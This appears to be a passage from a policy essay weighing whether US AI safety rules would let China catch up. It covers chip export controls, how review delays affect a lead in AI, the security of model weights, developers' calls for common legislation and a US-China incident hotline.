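The usual argument about China is that strict American rules would give it the lead in advanced AI, and with it great military and economic power, because Chinese developers won't wait for American safety tests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the strongest version of this argument, which says a country should avoid rules that slow its own developers and also try to slow its competitors. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that winning may not bring the dominance its supporters expect, and that cooperation could secure most of the benefits.

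Anthropic partly accepts the racing strategy. It holds that democracies must lead and wants to keep advanced chips from China, but its chief executive also wants the law to slow American developers. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra testified for the company before a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap (Chhabra, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic cites an estimate putting Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so the estimate doesn't measure the gap between China and the United States. Anthropic also benefits commercially when Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Still, if chips matter as much as Chhabra says, a few weeks of testing should have much less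 effect on whether China catches up.

How much a safety test reduces a country's lead in AI depends on what the test delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers, and both build a new generation of models every six months. A 30-day review before release doesn't slow American research if developers can start on the next model in the meantime. But if each review delays the next generation by a month, and Chinese developers keep to their schedule, the lead disappears after six generations, or three and a half years. The argument that safety checks would let China catch up is therefore much stronger against repeated pauses in training than against a short review before release.

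Some safety requirements also protect a country's lead in AI. If a foreign spy copies the weights of the best model, the country that trained it immediately loses its advantage, so time spent securing the weights, as in Anthropic's delay, can be worth more than the same time spent on training. China's own release check does little to slow work inside a laboratory.

### The case for common rules

Supporters of regulation reply that a common rule lets every developer wait without falling behind its competitors. If all must spend 30 days in review, the first to finish is still the first to release. In the two-firm game, each firm earns 5 instead of 3 under such a rule, so both should want it.

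Some developers do ask for a law. Amodei calls for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how far AI may speed up its own development, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Developers risk little by making these requests until a bill is close to passing, and the draft that Anthropic circulated in October was weaker than the main bill before Congress. Still, a law would let competitors delay their products together without the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

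A common rule also has to apply to every competitor. An American law can cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and probably any foreign company that sells to Americans, but not a Chinese laboratory that trains a model for its own government. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly for this reason, and supports talks with China on safety alongside export controls. He welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use the hotline to warn the other after an accident, but neither could use it to confirm that the other is testing its models, and each would need to know that before agreeing to wait.
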